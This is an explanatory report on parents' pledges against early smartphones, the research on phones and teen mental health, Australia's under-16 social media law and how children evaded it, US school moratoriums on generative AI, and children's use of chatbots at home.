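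In Britain, two friends set up a WhatsApp group in early 2024 that grew into Smartphone Free Childhood. Its Parent Pact asks parents to wait until at least the end of Year 9, when the child is about 14, before giving them a smartphone, and until 16 before allowing social media. Parents can see how many others in their child's school year have signed. The pact launched that September and passed 100,000 signatures within about six months. Wait Until 8th also has more than 100,000. Both are large for volunteer campaigns, but only a small share of families have signed up. England alone has about nine million school pupils, and roughly nine in ten British children own a phone by the age of 11.

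Whether ten families are enough depends on who they are. In a year group of 100 pupils, they make up a tenth, well short of the quarter that got groups to switch names in Centola and colleagues' experiment. But a child needs only three or four close friends without smartphones. In the same active group, a pledge could work very well for a child whose best friends' parents have signed and do almost nothing for one whose friends all have smartphones.

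Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether the pledges delay smartphones or make children happier. Simply comparing families that signed with families that didn't would be misleading, because parents who sign are mostly those who already wanted to wait. The same problem arises in research on American teenagers who pledged to abstain from sex until marriage. Peter Bearman and Hannah Brückner found in 2001 that pledgers started having sex considerably later than other teenagers, though only in schools where pledgers were a minority. In 2009 Janet Rosenbaum compared pledgers with non-pledgers who had held similar religious beliefs and attitudes to sex beforehand, and found no difference in sexual behaviour five years later. By then, 82 per cent of the pledgers denied ever having pledged. Parents deciding on a purchase are not much like teenagers deciding about sex, but smartphone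 pledges may also attract parents who would have waited anyway.

A pledge may still help those parents by giving them company and something to tell their children. But changing a norm depends more on whether the pledge persuades undecided parents, which signature counts don't measure.

### The associations against footbinding

The best-known precedent for such a pledge comes from China. For about a thousand years, Chinese mothers broke and bound their young daughters' feet to keep them small, which left many women in pain and barely able to walk. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Gerry Mackie asked why the practice ended in much of the country within a generation.

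According to Mackie, families believed that a girl with natural feet could not marry respectably, because other families would reject her. As long as everyone expected this, a mother who loved her daughter had a strong reason to bind the girl's feet, whatever she thought of the custom. Telling her that it was cruel would not help, since she knew how much it hurt. Emperors had also tried and failed to ban footbinding.

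Reformers in the late nineteenth century told people that women elsewhere in the world did not bind their feet, explained the benefits of natural feet, and formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons solved the marriage problem, because families that gave up binding could find husbands for their daughters among the other members. An association could work without the whole town, as long as it was large enough for members to do better together than by going back to the custom. Members then had a reason to recruit their neighbours, since each new family meant more possible matches. In one rural area south of Beijing, according to figures Mackie cites, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899, and to zero by 1919.

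The pledges had to be public. If families had changed their minds privately, each would still have expected the others to insist on small feet, which is the problem of pluralistic ignorance again. Wait Until 8th follows the same logic by holding each pledge until enough families have joined and then revealing their names.

The Chinese reformers who opposed footbinding had an easier task in some ways than parents who want to delay phones. A mother decided once, while her daughter was small, whether to bind her feet, and after a few years the result could not be undone or hidden. Parents who delay a phone have to keep refusing for several years, while a child who wants one can borrow a friend's or buy an old one. Girls probably seldom asked to have their feet bound. No company advertised footbinding, and it gave mothers no benefit comparable to being able to reach a child on the way home from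 school. The marriage pledge also protected the marriage prospects that a daughter with unbound feet would otherwise have lost, whereas a phone pledge gives a child some classmates without phones, who may not be the friends she wants.

Historians also dispute how much the associations achieved in China. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed about 1,800 elderly women for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) and found that girls with bound feet had often done hours of sedentary handwork, such as spinning cotton. They argue that binding helped mothers keep young daughters at this work, and that it declined when factory-made cloth destroyed the trade. If so, part of the change that Mackie attributes to coordinated expectations had an economic cause, and villages with no association might have given up binding anyway. Mackie's account still explains why binding ended so quickly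 once it began to decline. Parents' pledges about phones have no similar economic change to help them, since demand for phones shows no sign of falling.

### Do phones harm teenagers' mental health?

Most parents who sign these pledges are thinking about the damage they believe smartphones and social media do to children's mental health, rather than about coordination problems. Many got the argument from *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt.

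Haidt argues that between about 2010 and 2015 teenagers in rich countries moved their social lives onto smartphones, and that this "great rewiring" caused much of the rise in anxiety and depression that followed. He proposes that phones reduce teenagers' sleep and time with friends, break up their attention and can become addictive. He wants parents and schools to adopt four norms: no smartphones before about 14, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and much more unsupervised play.

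He notes that the rate of major depression among American teenagers more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, and that similar trends appeared in other English-speaking countries at about the same time. In one British dataset he cites, girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about three times as likely to be depressed as those who spent none. He also cites a natural experiment studied by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, in which Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Using difference-in-differences, they showed that students' mental health got worse by a little under 0.1 standard deviations after Facebook arrived.

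The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed the book in *Nature* and wrote that its central claim "is not supported by science". She accepts that many teenagers are struggling, but argues that the studies mostly show correlations, and that young people who already have problems use social media more or differently. She points to other possible causes, including poverty, violence and the lasting effects of the 2008 financial crisis. She also worries that blaming phones will draw money and attention away from the shortage of mental health care.

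In a 2019 study of more than 350,000 teenagers in Britain and the United States, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found only a small link between digital technology use and wellbeing. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. The link between eating potatoes and wellbeing was nearly as large. They ran every analysis they considered reasonable, because researchers who choose among thousands of possible analyses can find almost any result. In 2023 Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared the spread of Facebook with wellbeing across 72 countries and found no sign of widespread harm.

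Haidt and his frequent co-author Jean Twenge replied that the potato comparison hid the problem because Orben and Przybylski had combined television with social media, and boys with girls. When Twenge, Haidt and others reanalysed some of the same data in 2022, they found considerably stronger links between social media and poor mental health among girls. Orben's later work is slightly closer to their view. In 2022 she and her colleagues, including Przybylski, reported that heavier social media use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

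More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether studies of individuals can settle the matter. If social media harms teenagers by replacing the places where they used to meet, then a girl who doesn't use it suffers too, because her friends are at home on their phones. Comparing users with non-users would miss that harm, and an experiment that paid one girl to quit might make her lonelier. Haidt is right about this, and Bursztyn and colleagues' findings on non-users support him. But the argument also makes his theory harder to test and leaves him relying on national trends, where phones are only one of many things that changed.

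Social media probably does some harm to some teenagers, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the rise in depression. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that even reviews of reviews have found only small associations. Lightfoot and Lewer (2026), in *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*, announced a better test, a large randomised trial of limits on social media that is due to begin in the English city of Bradford in September 2026. The researchers plan to assign limits to whole year groups so that friends cut back together, which could reveal collective effects that earlier experiments missed.

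Haidt also argues that if he is mistaken, children will have got their phones a few years late, whereas if his critics are mistaken, a generation will have suffered needlessly. Precautionary advice to avoid alcohol in pregnancy rests on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, which is that precautions have drawbacks too. A lonely or gay teenager in a small town, for example, may depend on friends they can reach only online. The case for helping people out of a collective trap also doesn't depend on proof of illness. If most people in a group wish a product didn't exist, that is a reason to help them, even if it has never made anyone depressed.

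### Australia's law

In late November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts without waiting for parents to coordinate or researchers to agree. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. The eClinicalMedicine editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a government-commissioned study in which 96 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media and about 70 per cent of those had seen harmful content.

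The law makes companies alone responsible for taking "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. It does not punish children or parents. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considered ten services to be covered by the law: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies may choose how to check ages, but eSafety has told them that asking users for their age isn't enough by itself. Children may still watch anything a platform shows to people without an account, which matters particularly for YouTube.

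Two studies followed children through the first three months of Australia's minimum age law for social media. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and 408 of them again afterwards. In the second survey, more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

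Barnes and colleagues' main test compared teenagers just below 16 with those just above. The two groups are almost the same age, but the law applies only to the younger one, so a sudden jump in daily use at 16 would suggest that the law was working. They found no clear jump, but only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −92 to +83, which is too wide to rule out even large effects in either direction. The researchers had planned the study to detect a fall in daily use from 90 to 45 per cent, so it could not have picked up a modest effect.

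The simpler figures are a little more encouraging for the government. Daily social media use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. A rough difference-in-differences estimate would put the effect at 18 percentage points. However, the older group had only about 100 members, and daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds.

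The regulator's evaluation is larger and more representative. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is part of a two-year study designed with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The study began with 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. The three-month results come from 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both surveys. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who had used one in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

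The law restricts accounts, but newspapers have mostly quoted figures for social media use, which make the law look weaker than it is. It reduced the number of account holders under the age limit by about a fifth within three months, which is still a poor result for a law meant to cover all of them.

### How children stayed on

Most children who still had an account hadn't needed a trick to keep it. Half told eSafety that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37 per cent had accounts that listed them as 16 or older, and 18 per cent said an age check had got their age wrong. (Children could give more than one reason.) Tricks were less common, with 12 per cent using make-up, someone else's ID or something similar, 11 per cent getting help from a parent, and 7 per cent using a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be in another country. Barnes and colleagues also found under-16s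 using fake accounts (15 to 19 per cent, depending on age) and other people's accounts (9 to 29 per cent).

The checks that did take place were not hard to pass. A 15-year-old called Clemmie lost her Instagram account and got back on by scanning her mother's ID, according to The Queenslander's *'I went from 15 to 53'* (2026). Her schoolmate Eva scanned her own face and passed.

A child who evades an age limit can end up less protected than before. A platform that has recorded Clemmie's age as 53 has no reason to give her the settings it designed for teenagers. LifeLab, a health education programme in Southampton, warned of this in evidence on a possible British limit, and said that children whose parents know little about the internet would bear most of the risk. In its survey, 81 per cent supported restrictions on particular features, but only 46 per cent supported a minimum age for signing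 up.

Parents also seem to know less about their children's social media use. Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous month, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may assume that the law has stopped it. One parent told eSafety that a child had deleted the apps, then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs". eSafety also suggests that publicity before the law took effect may have made parents unusually attentive at the time of the first survey. If the change is real, it is a serious problem, because a child who is bullied or threatened online may be slower to tell a parent about an account that isn't supposed to exist.

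Children sent messages and played online games more often than before, but their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Their sleep, self-esteem and distress did not change either, which is unsurprising, since most children were still using the same apps.

### Beliefs moved further than behaviour

The results most relevant to norms concern what children and parents think other families do. The share of children who believed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent. The share of parents who said that accounts were common among their child's peers fell from 73 to 60 per cent, and the share who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 23 to 17 per cent. One child aged 10 to 12 was a little sad about the law but said "it took the pressure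 off having what everyone else has".

These beliefs keep people in a collective trap. A pledge is meant to change them ten families at a time, but a poorly enforced law shifted them across a whole country in three months.

Most children still used social media, though, so people who stopped believing this were now mistaken. This may be a kind of pluralistic ignorance in reverse, in which the law leads people to think a practice is rarer than it is. The mistake could strengthen the norm if parents keep their children off social media because they think other parents are doing so. It could also disappear as soon as children learn from each other how many still use it. The share of parents who worried that their own child would be left out hardly changed, from 27.7 to 28.4 per cent. There was also no comparison group, so months of news coverage may have changed people's answers as much as the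 law did.

Parents and children also disagree about the right age for an account. On average, children said 13.6, close to the platforms' old minimum of 13, while parents said about 15. Roughly two-thirds of parents supported the law both before and after it took effect.

### Enforcement and the government's defence

On 31 March 2026 the regulator announced that it was focusing its investigations on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026) reported that the regulator expected to decide on enforcement by mid-year. In June the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, conceded that too many children were still on social media and that the ban was too easy to avoid, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026).

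eSafety issued the first penalty on 9 December 2026, the day before the law's first anniversary, fining TikTok A$364,000 for allegedly withholding documents from an investigation. The maximum fine for failing to take reasonable steps had by then risen from the A$49.5 million cited by Barnes and colleagues to A$109.2 million, but no company had yet had to pay a fine for that failure. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had removed 1.5 million accounts by the end of November. CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports that the government accuses the big platforms of complying slowly to discourage other countries from passing similar laws. The platforms have a motive to do so, since a visible failure in Australia would be a good argument against such a law in a larger market.

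Hannah Jarman, a researcher at Deakin University, told The Queenslander that more than nine in ten of the 12- to 17-year-olds she surveyed in the first eight months reported no change in their social media use. Her sample included 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law doesn't cover. Jarman prefers Australia's new duty of care, which parliament passed in late 2026 and which takes effect in November 2027. It will require companies to protect children from harmful content and to let users switch off feeds chosen by an algorithm. Clemmie and Eva told the reporter they would probably leave those feeds on.

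The government replies that an age limit sets a standard, which people take years to accept. *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the government compared the law to a minimum drinking age after the regulator published its findings. Many teenagers drink before the legal age, but few people think shops should therefore be allowed to sell them beer. Parents who refuse to let their children use social media can point to the law, and over time more parents will refuse.

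This argument has some merit. American drinking-age laws reduced crashes even though many 19-year-olds kept drinking. The early change in what Australian parents believe about one another is also what the theory predicts. Susanne Schweizer, a researcher who worked with Bilston, says in The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health* that attitudes often change before behaviour and that it is too early to judge the law.

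But Australia's age limit has lacked the enforcement that drinking-age laws have. A shop assistant who sells beer to a 15-year-old has to look at the customer and risks a fine, whereas half of the children who kept their accounts said that a platform hadn't asked about their age. Drinking-age laws also made alcohol harder to buy from the start, without waiting for attitudes to change. Age checks can work online when companies apply them. Barnes and colleagues cite falls of 30 to 50 per cent in visits to pornographic websites after Britain required such checks, although VPN subscriptions surged at the same time.

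The government's argument that the law needs time should be testable. The clearest test is of children who were about ten when the law began, most of whom had not yet opened accounts. Parents find it much easier to refuse a first account than to take one away, so if the standard is taking hold, fewer of these children should have accounts at 13 than 13-year-olds did in 2025. There is already a hint of this, since pressure to conform fell among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds but not among parents of older children. If these children sign up at the old rate, that would count against the government's argument.

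Several other governments committed themselves to age limits before eSafety's own twelve-month survey of Australia's ban, which was scheduled for November and December 2026. Britain announced a limit of 16, with some additional restrictions, on 15 June 2026, and France's National Assembly has passed one of 15. Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are moving towards similar laws, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a study of teenagers in Bradford, cites a 2024 survey in which 72 per cent of British adults supported a ban for under-16s, and predicts that politicians will act before the evidence is conclusive.

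## Generative AI in classrooms

New York City, which runs the largest school system in the United States, has banned AI from classrooms twice. The first ban, in January 2023, blocked the chatbot ChatGPT and lasted about four months. The second began in September 2026, applies to nearly 600,000 children and covers far more software. School officials introduced the first ban largely on their own initiative, but parents campaigned for months for the second, so the second will probably be harder for them to drop.

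### How New York changed its mind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, teachers quickly realised it could do much of their pupils' homework. Los Angeles blocked it in December, New York followed in January, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland did the same soon after. By May, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, wanted to "embrace" it, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). New York's ban had covered only school devices and networks, so pupils could still open ChatGPT on their own phones, and no organised movement of parents defended the ban.

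The city published draft guidance in March 2026 and gave the public 45 days to comment. The guidance sorted uses of AI into traffic-light colours and put almost everything pupils might do under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. The current chancellor, Kamar Samuels, called AI a "powerful tool" for making teachers more efficient, according to News 12.

Many parents used the time to demand a ban. Kelly Clancy, the mother of a city school pupil, had founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, and a coalition of parents, teachers and students had been campaigning since the previous autumn. City Council member Lincoln Restler said dozens of parents had complained to him about children learning to read by talking to AI programs. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) reports that a majority of the council endorsed a pause. In June Samuels admitted that the draft had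 "missed the mark", and in July the district paused software purchases.

The campaign may also have changed what parents believed about one another. A mother who disliked her son's reading software might have assumed that other families liked it, until she heard them complain at a public meeting.

### What the moratorium covers

On 2 September 2026, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' direct use of generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. It covers 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through 8th grade, when pupils are about 13. The policy also limits the time children spend on their own screens in class.

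| Grades | Student-facing generative AI | Individual screen time in class |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | Not allowed | None |
| 3 to 5 | Not allowed | At most 30 minutes a day recommended |
| 6 to 8 | Not allowed | At most 45 minutes a day recommended |
| 9 to 12 | Approved pilots and career courses only | No limit set |

New York City bars companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain an ongoing, personal relationship with users, in every grade. It will let at most 50,000 high school pupils try one of five approved AI products under a teacher's supervision. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) describes one, Quill, which pupils will use to practise close reading for up to 15 minutes a week. Another, Edia, will coach them through maths problems for up to 20 minutes a week. Every high school pupil will also take two 45-minute lessons a year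 on how AI works, its biases and its risks.

According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not for grading or for decisions such as whether a pupil moves up a year.

Mamdani compared AI to cooking, which a six-year-old is too young to do safely and a 16-year-old can learn. He said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026). This is a precautionary argument, like the advice to avoid all alcohol in pregnancy, and it puts the burden of proof on the sellers. A state senator at the same event was glad the city wouldn't wait a decade for evidence, as he thought it had with phones.

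Campaigners welcomed the policy, but they had asked for two years, and some wanted it to cover high schools as well. Clancy called the pilots a "gift" to the technology industry, as Gould reports in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (2026). Mamdani had said that none of the five products were chatbots, but Gould found that some include chatbots to help with reading, maths or grammar.

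A one-year policy with a review at the end is close to what Orben recommends for new technologies. A coalition of students, parents, teachers, officials and experts will report in April 2027. But the city will have trouble learning much by then, because the moratorium applies to every school up to 8th grade, which leaves no similar schools in the city for comparison, and the report is due before the school year ends. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) also reports that officials have admitted having little hard data on how much schools were already using AI.

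The city could learn more from its pilots. High schools apply to take part and officials choose among them, so the chosen schools may well be more enthusiastic about AI or better run than the rest. If more schools apply than the city can accept, officials could choose by lottery and compare the schools that get a place with those that don't, which would cost almost nothing.

### Los Angeles, Chicago and Miami

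Los Angeles announced its own one-year moratorium on the same day. It is stricter about age, covering all of the district's estimated 378,000 pupils, including high school pupils. Previously, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools if they had completed a lesson on digital citizenship. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that the decision surprised even school board members. Parents who had come to the meeting to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches at the podium to give thanks instead.

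In Chicago, the parents' group Illinois Families for Public Schools asked candidates for the city's first fully elected school board to sign a pledge that included a three-year ban on AI. The ban would apply to teachers as well as pupils, which goes well beyond New York's policy. By 1 September, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed (Koumpilova, 2026, *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?*). The group published each candidate's answer in a scorecard, *CPS Board Candidates*, which later showed 24 signatures, one refusal and 21 candidates who hadn't responded.

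Some candidates told Koumpilova that the pledge went too far, but only one publicly refused to sign it. The silence of the other 21 suggests that many candidates thought it risky to take either side. Kelleher (2026) reports in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* that the district had said nothing about a moratorium a month after the November election. The new board had not yet taken office, so it is too early to say whether the signatures will have any effect.

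Miami-Dade, the third-largest American district, also blocked chatbots at first. It then trained more than 1,000 teachers and in 2025 began giving Google's chatbot, Gemini, to more than 100,000 high school pupils. Officials argued that pupils would encounter AI at work and should learn to use it at school. Estonia began a similar national programme in September 2025, aimed at about 20,000 pupils in the 10th and 11th grades.

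New York and Miami disagree less than their headlines suggest. New York's full ban ends at about the age when Miami students began to get access to a chatbot. The cities differ mainly on how much AI a 15-year-old should use at school. Miami provides a chatbot for general schoolwork, while New York allows a few minutes a week with a product that the city has vetted.

Most American school districts have neither banned AI nor given it to everyone. At least 37 states have published guidance, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026), but in most schools individual teachers decide. Altavena (2026), in *The fight over screens in schools has no political home*, found that both Republican and Democratic candidates backed limits on AI and screens in the midterm elections.

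### Do parents want AI in schools?

Two surveys from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026), 56 per cent of American parents want schools to block pupils' use of AI completely, and another quarter want less of it than there is now. In *Survey* (Rubin, 2026), 77 per cent want schools to teach pupils to use AI tools effectively.

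| | Institute for Family Studies | National Parents Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Think tank that promotes marriage and family life | Parents' advocacy group that wants schools to teach AI |
| Sample | 2,000 parents of school-age children | 1,528 parents of public school pupils, surveyed online |
| Timing | Before the 2026–27 school year | 7–11 September 2026 |
| Subject | How much AI pupils should have at school | Support for a series of separate policies |
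| Main result | 56% want a complete block | 77% want pupils taught to use AI |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because a parent can want a school to teach pupils about AI without wanting them to use chatbots there. In the survey that produced the 77 per cent figure, 71 per cent of parents also supported banning pupils from using AI chatbots during the school day. The two shares add up to 148 per cent, so at least 48 per cent of parents must have supported both policies.

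But it is hard to teach pupils to use a tool effectively if they aren't allowed to use it, so some parents may not have thought the combination through. Survey respondents also tend to agree with proposals that sound sensible. In this survey, 79 per cent wanted every teacher trained in AI, 81 per cent wanted to stop schools buying unproven technology and 85 per cent wanted lessons on AI safety. Because nearly every policy got around 80 per cent support, the 77 per cent for teaching AI is less impressive.

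In an earlier survey by the same group, in May, only 12 per cent of parents said that schools should stay away from AI altogether, whereas 56 per cent supported the ban described in the Institute for Family Studies survey. The May wording describes a more drastic ban, since it could rule out teachers' use of AI and lessons about it as well as pupils' use. Some parents may also have hardened their views over the summer. Neither explanation seems enough to account for the whole gap.

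Both sponsors have a position to defend. The National Parents Union's *Where parents actually stand on AI* (2026) argues that parents don't want bans, and highlights the finding that only 1 per cent want no screen time for learning. But that question was about screens, and a parent can accept a maths game on a tablet and still object to a chatbot. The finding that 71 per cent want chatbots out of the school day appears further down the same page. The survey also took place within days of the announcements in New York and Los Angeles, when parents had just been hearing about bans.

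Together, the surveys are good evidence that most parents would accept limits on chatbots during school hours. They are much weaker evidence about norms, because parents reported only their own preferences. The results therefore can't show whether parents who dislike classroom AI wrongly assume that most others welcome it.

*AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Walker, 2026) cites a poll by NPR and Ipsos in which 55 per cent of teachers said that pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work. More than half said that their school had given them no guidance on how to handle AI. If pupils believe the same about their classmates, an honest pupil may feel foolish for spending three hours on an essay that they think everyone else finishes in ten minutes.

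### What experiments show about learning

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment that found harm, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. They randomly assigned classes to practise maths with only their notes and textbooks, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutor version that had teachers' hints and instructions not to give away answers. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took a test without any help.

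During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than pupils with only their notes, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. After the researchers took both chatbots away, pupils who had used the ordinary one scored 17 per cent lower than the notes-only group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

Many pupils simply asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, and they didn't realise afterwards that they had learned less. A parent who saw only the practice sheets would have thought that both chatbots worked very well. But even the AI tutor, which more than doubled pupils' practice scores, had no measurable effect on what they could do alone.

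The chatbots ran on GPT-4, which often got these problems wrong. Today's models make far fewer mistakes, but that might not help, because a more accurate chatbot is even more tempting to copy from.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues found large learning gains from an AI tutor at Harvard in the same year. They taught two physics topics to 194 students in an introductory course. Half the students studied the first topic at home with the tutor while the other half attended class, and they swapped for the second topic. The classes were good, with students solving problems in groups and instructors helping them. Even so, the median gain on a test was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the typical student spent 49 minutes using it, compared with an hour in class.

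The instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. The students took the test straight after the lesson, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered later. Harvard undergraduates are also better than most teenagers at working alone.

In 2024, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone randomly offered some first-year senior secondary pupils in Nigeria a six-week after-school programme in which they used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with a teacher's guidance, mainly to practise English. Pupils offered the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others on a final test, and a little over 0.2 higher in English. These effects are large compared with those found for phone bans. However, the comparison group had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may have come from extra time with a teacher.

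The experiments suggest that the design of the tool and the presence of a teacher matter more than whether pupils use AI at all. They support New York's approach to high school, which allows a few tools meant to leave the thinking to the pupil, more than Los Angeles's ban on every tool for every teenager. But nobody has yet shown that New York's five products work, and the results from the Turkish tutor suggest that a well-designed tool may avoid harm without improving learning.

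None of these experiments included children young enough to fall under New York's moratorium. For an eight-year-old learning to write a paragraph, the case for a ban rests on caution and on teachers' judgement that children need to struggle with the task themselves. That is a reasonable basis for a one-year pause but a weaker one for a permanent rule, which would need trials with children of that age.

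### When AI comes with the laptop

Teachers can spot a phone on a desk more easily than AI built into a search engine or a slide-making program. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Stanford professor Victor Lee says it may be impossible to switch off generative AI for a whole school. Graphics programs use it to suggest layouts, and some translation and read-aloud tools depend on it. Companies also add AI to products that schools have already bought, sometimes through a routine update.

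New York said it would remove or disable AI features in more than 38 programs, but didn't name them at the announcement. Samuels has conceded there may be others. Asked about enforcement, Mamdani said the city trusted its teachers and principals to comply. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, objected that teachers shouldn't have to work out which software breaks the rules, and wanted the city to be tougher with the companies that sell it.

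The largest of those companies is Google, whose Chromebooks are in about 80 per cent of American classrooms, according to a lawsuit against it. In early November, Google said that schools that banned AI would lose access to its search engine. Gould reports in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (2026) that Mamdani accused the company of using its monopoly power to force AI on schools. Google then said that schools could turn off the Gemini chatbot and keep Search, but Search's AI features would stay, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026).

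Los Angeles first told pupils to ignore the AI summaries above their search results, which is hard to do once they have read them. In November it disabled the summaries on school devices, and in December Chicago promised to filter them out too. On 1 December parents from eight states sued Google for a court order to remove Gemini from its education products. They did not ask for money. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) quotes Google's reply that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms.

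The dispute matters for norms because whoever sets the default affects what looks ordinary. An AI answer above every search result will probably make using AI seem normal to a child, much as tobacco companies' ashtrays did for smoking.

Clancy dismisses the claim that AI is too widespread to ban as "a lazy argument", and says that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. The search summaries partly support her view. Google said it couldn't take AI out of its search engine, but Los Angeles hid the summaries within three months. Smaller districts may find this harder, because they have fewer technical staff and less bargaining power.

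Homework is the bigger gap in these policies. Los Angeles can filter a pupil's own laptop only while the pupil is signed in to a school account. New York treats AI-written work as plagiarism, with penalties up to suspension, but teachers told Gould such work is common and hard to prove. Samuels hopes the moratorium will start conversations at home, as he says the phone ban did, but the English research on phone bans gives little reason to expect that a school rule will change what pupils do at home.

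A norm against AI-written homework will therefore depend mostly on pupils and parents. Schools could make the norm easier to follow by having pupils write more of their graded work in class, where a teacher can see them. That would also reduce the unfairness to honest pupils.

### Disabled pupils, language learners and children without help at home

Critics worry most about pupils who rely on technology to take part in lessons. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, told Walker that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English, and warned against getting rid of it.

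New York exempts assistive technology in a disabled child's formal support plan from the ban and the screen limits. A pupil with severe cerebral palsy can still type with eye-tracking software for as long as the work takes. Pupils learning English can also keep necessary tools, such as an approved app that translates between them and their teachers.

As written, these exceptions answer most of the objection. The difficult cases are children who struggle but have no formal support plan, such as a dyslexic eight-year-old whom nobody has assessed. The city says teachers can raise other useful tools with the staff member who coordinates support plans, but that depends on a busy teacher noticing the problem. Parents who know how the system works will also find it easier to get their child a plan.

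Supporters of AI in schools also argue that a ban widens the gap between rich and poor, because children with well-informed parents will learn to use AI at home while others will lose the one place where an adult might have taught them. Cassie Creswell, who heads the group behind the Chicago pledge, thinks the risks of AI outweigh the benefits and says children can learn everything they need with little technology.

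Chatbots are often free, so children in poorer families may lack guidance more than access. The Turkish experiment suggests that lacking guidance could be the more serious disadvantage. A child may learn something from a chatbot if his mother insists on seeing a first draft, but may just copy the answer if he is alone until eight in the evening. A school ban does nothing for the child who is alone, but a school that hands out an ordinary chatbot without much teaching could make matters worse.

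The argument about inequality therefore supports teaching pupils about AI more than it supports using AI in every lesson. New York offers high school pupils only 90 minutes of lessons about AI a year, and its announcement included none for younger children, many of whom can already open a chatbot on a parent's phone.

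## Chatbots and AI companions used by children at home

At home, children can use chatbots that their schools block, usually with no adult watching. Many use ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT, and some also use companion chatbots, such as the invented characters on Character.AI. The uses overlap, because a lonely 14-year-old can also confide in an assistant built to answer questions.

### How many children use them, and what parents know

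SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families and campaigns for regulation, commissioned the survey. Hoodline's *SF Kids Ditch Adults For Chatbots, Turning AI Into Tutor And Confidant* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the children had used AI, a figure that includes any who had asked it only one question.

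Teenagers mostly use chatbots to look things up and get help with homework. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents, 64 per cent of the teenagers said they used chatbots. Twelve per cent had used one for emotional support or advice, which would be roughly two and a half million American teenagers.

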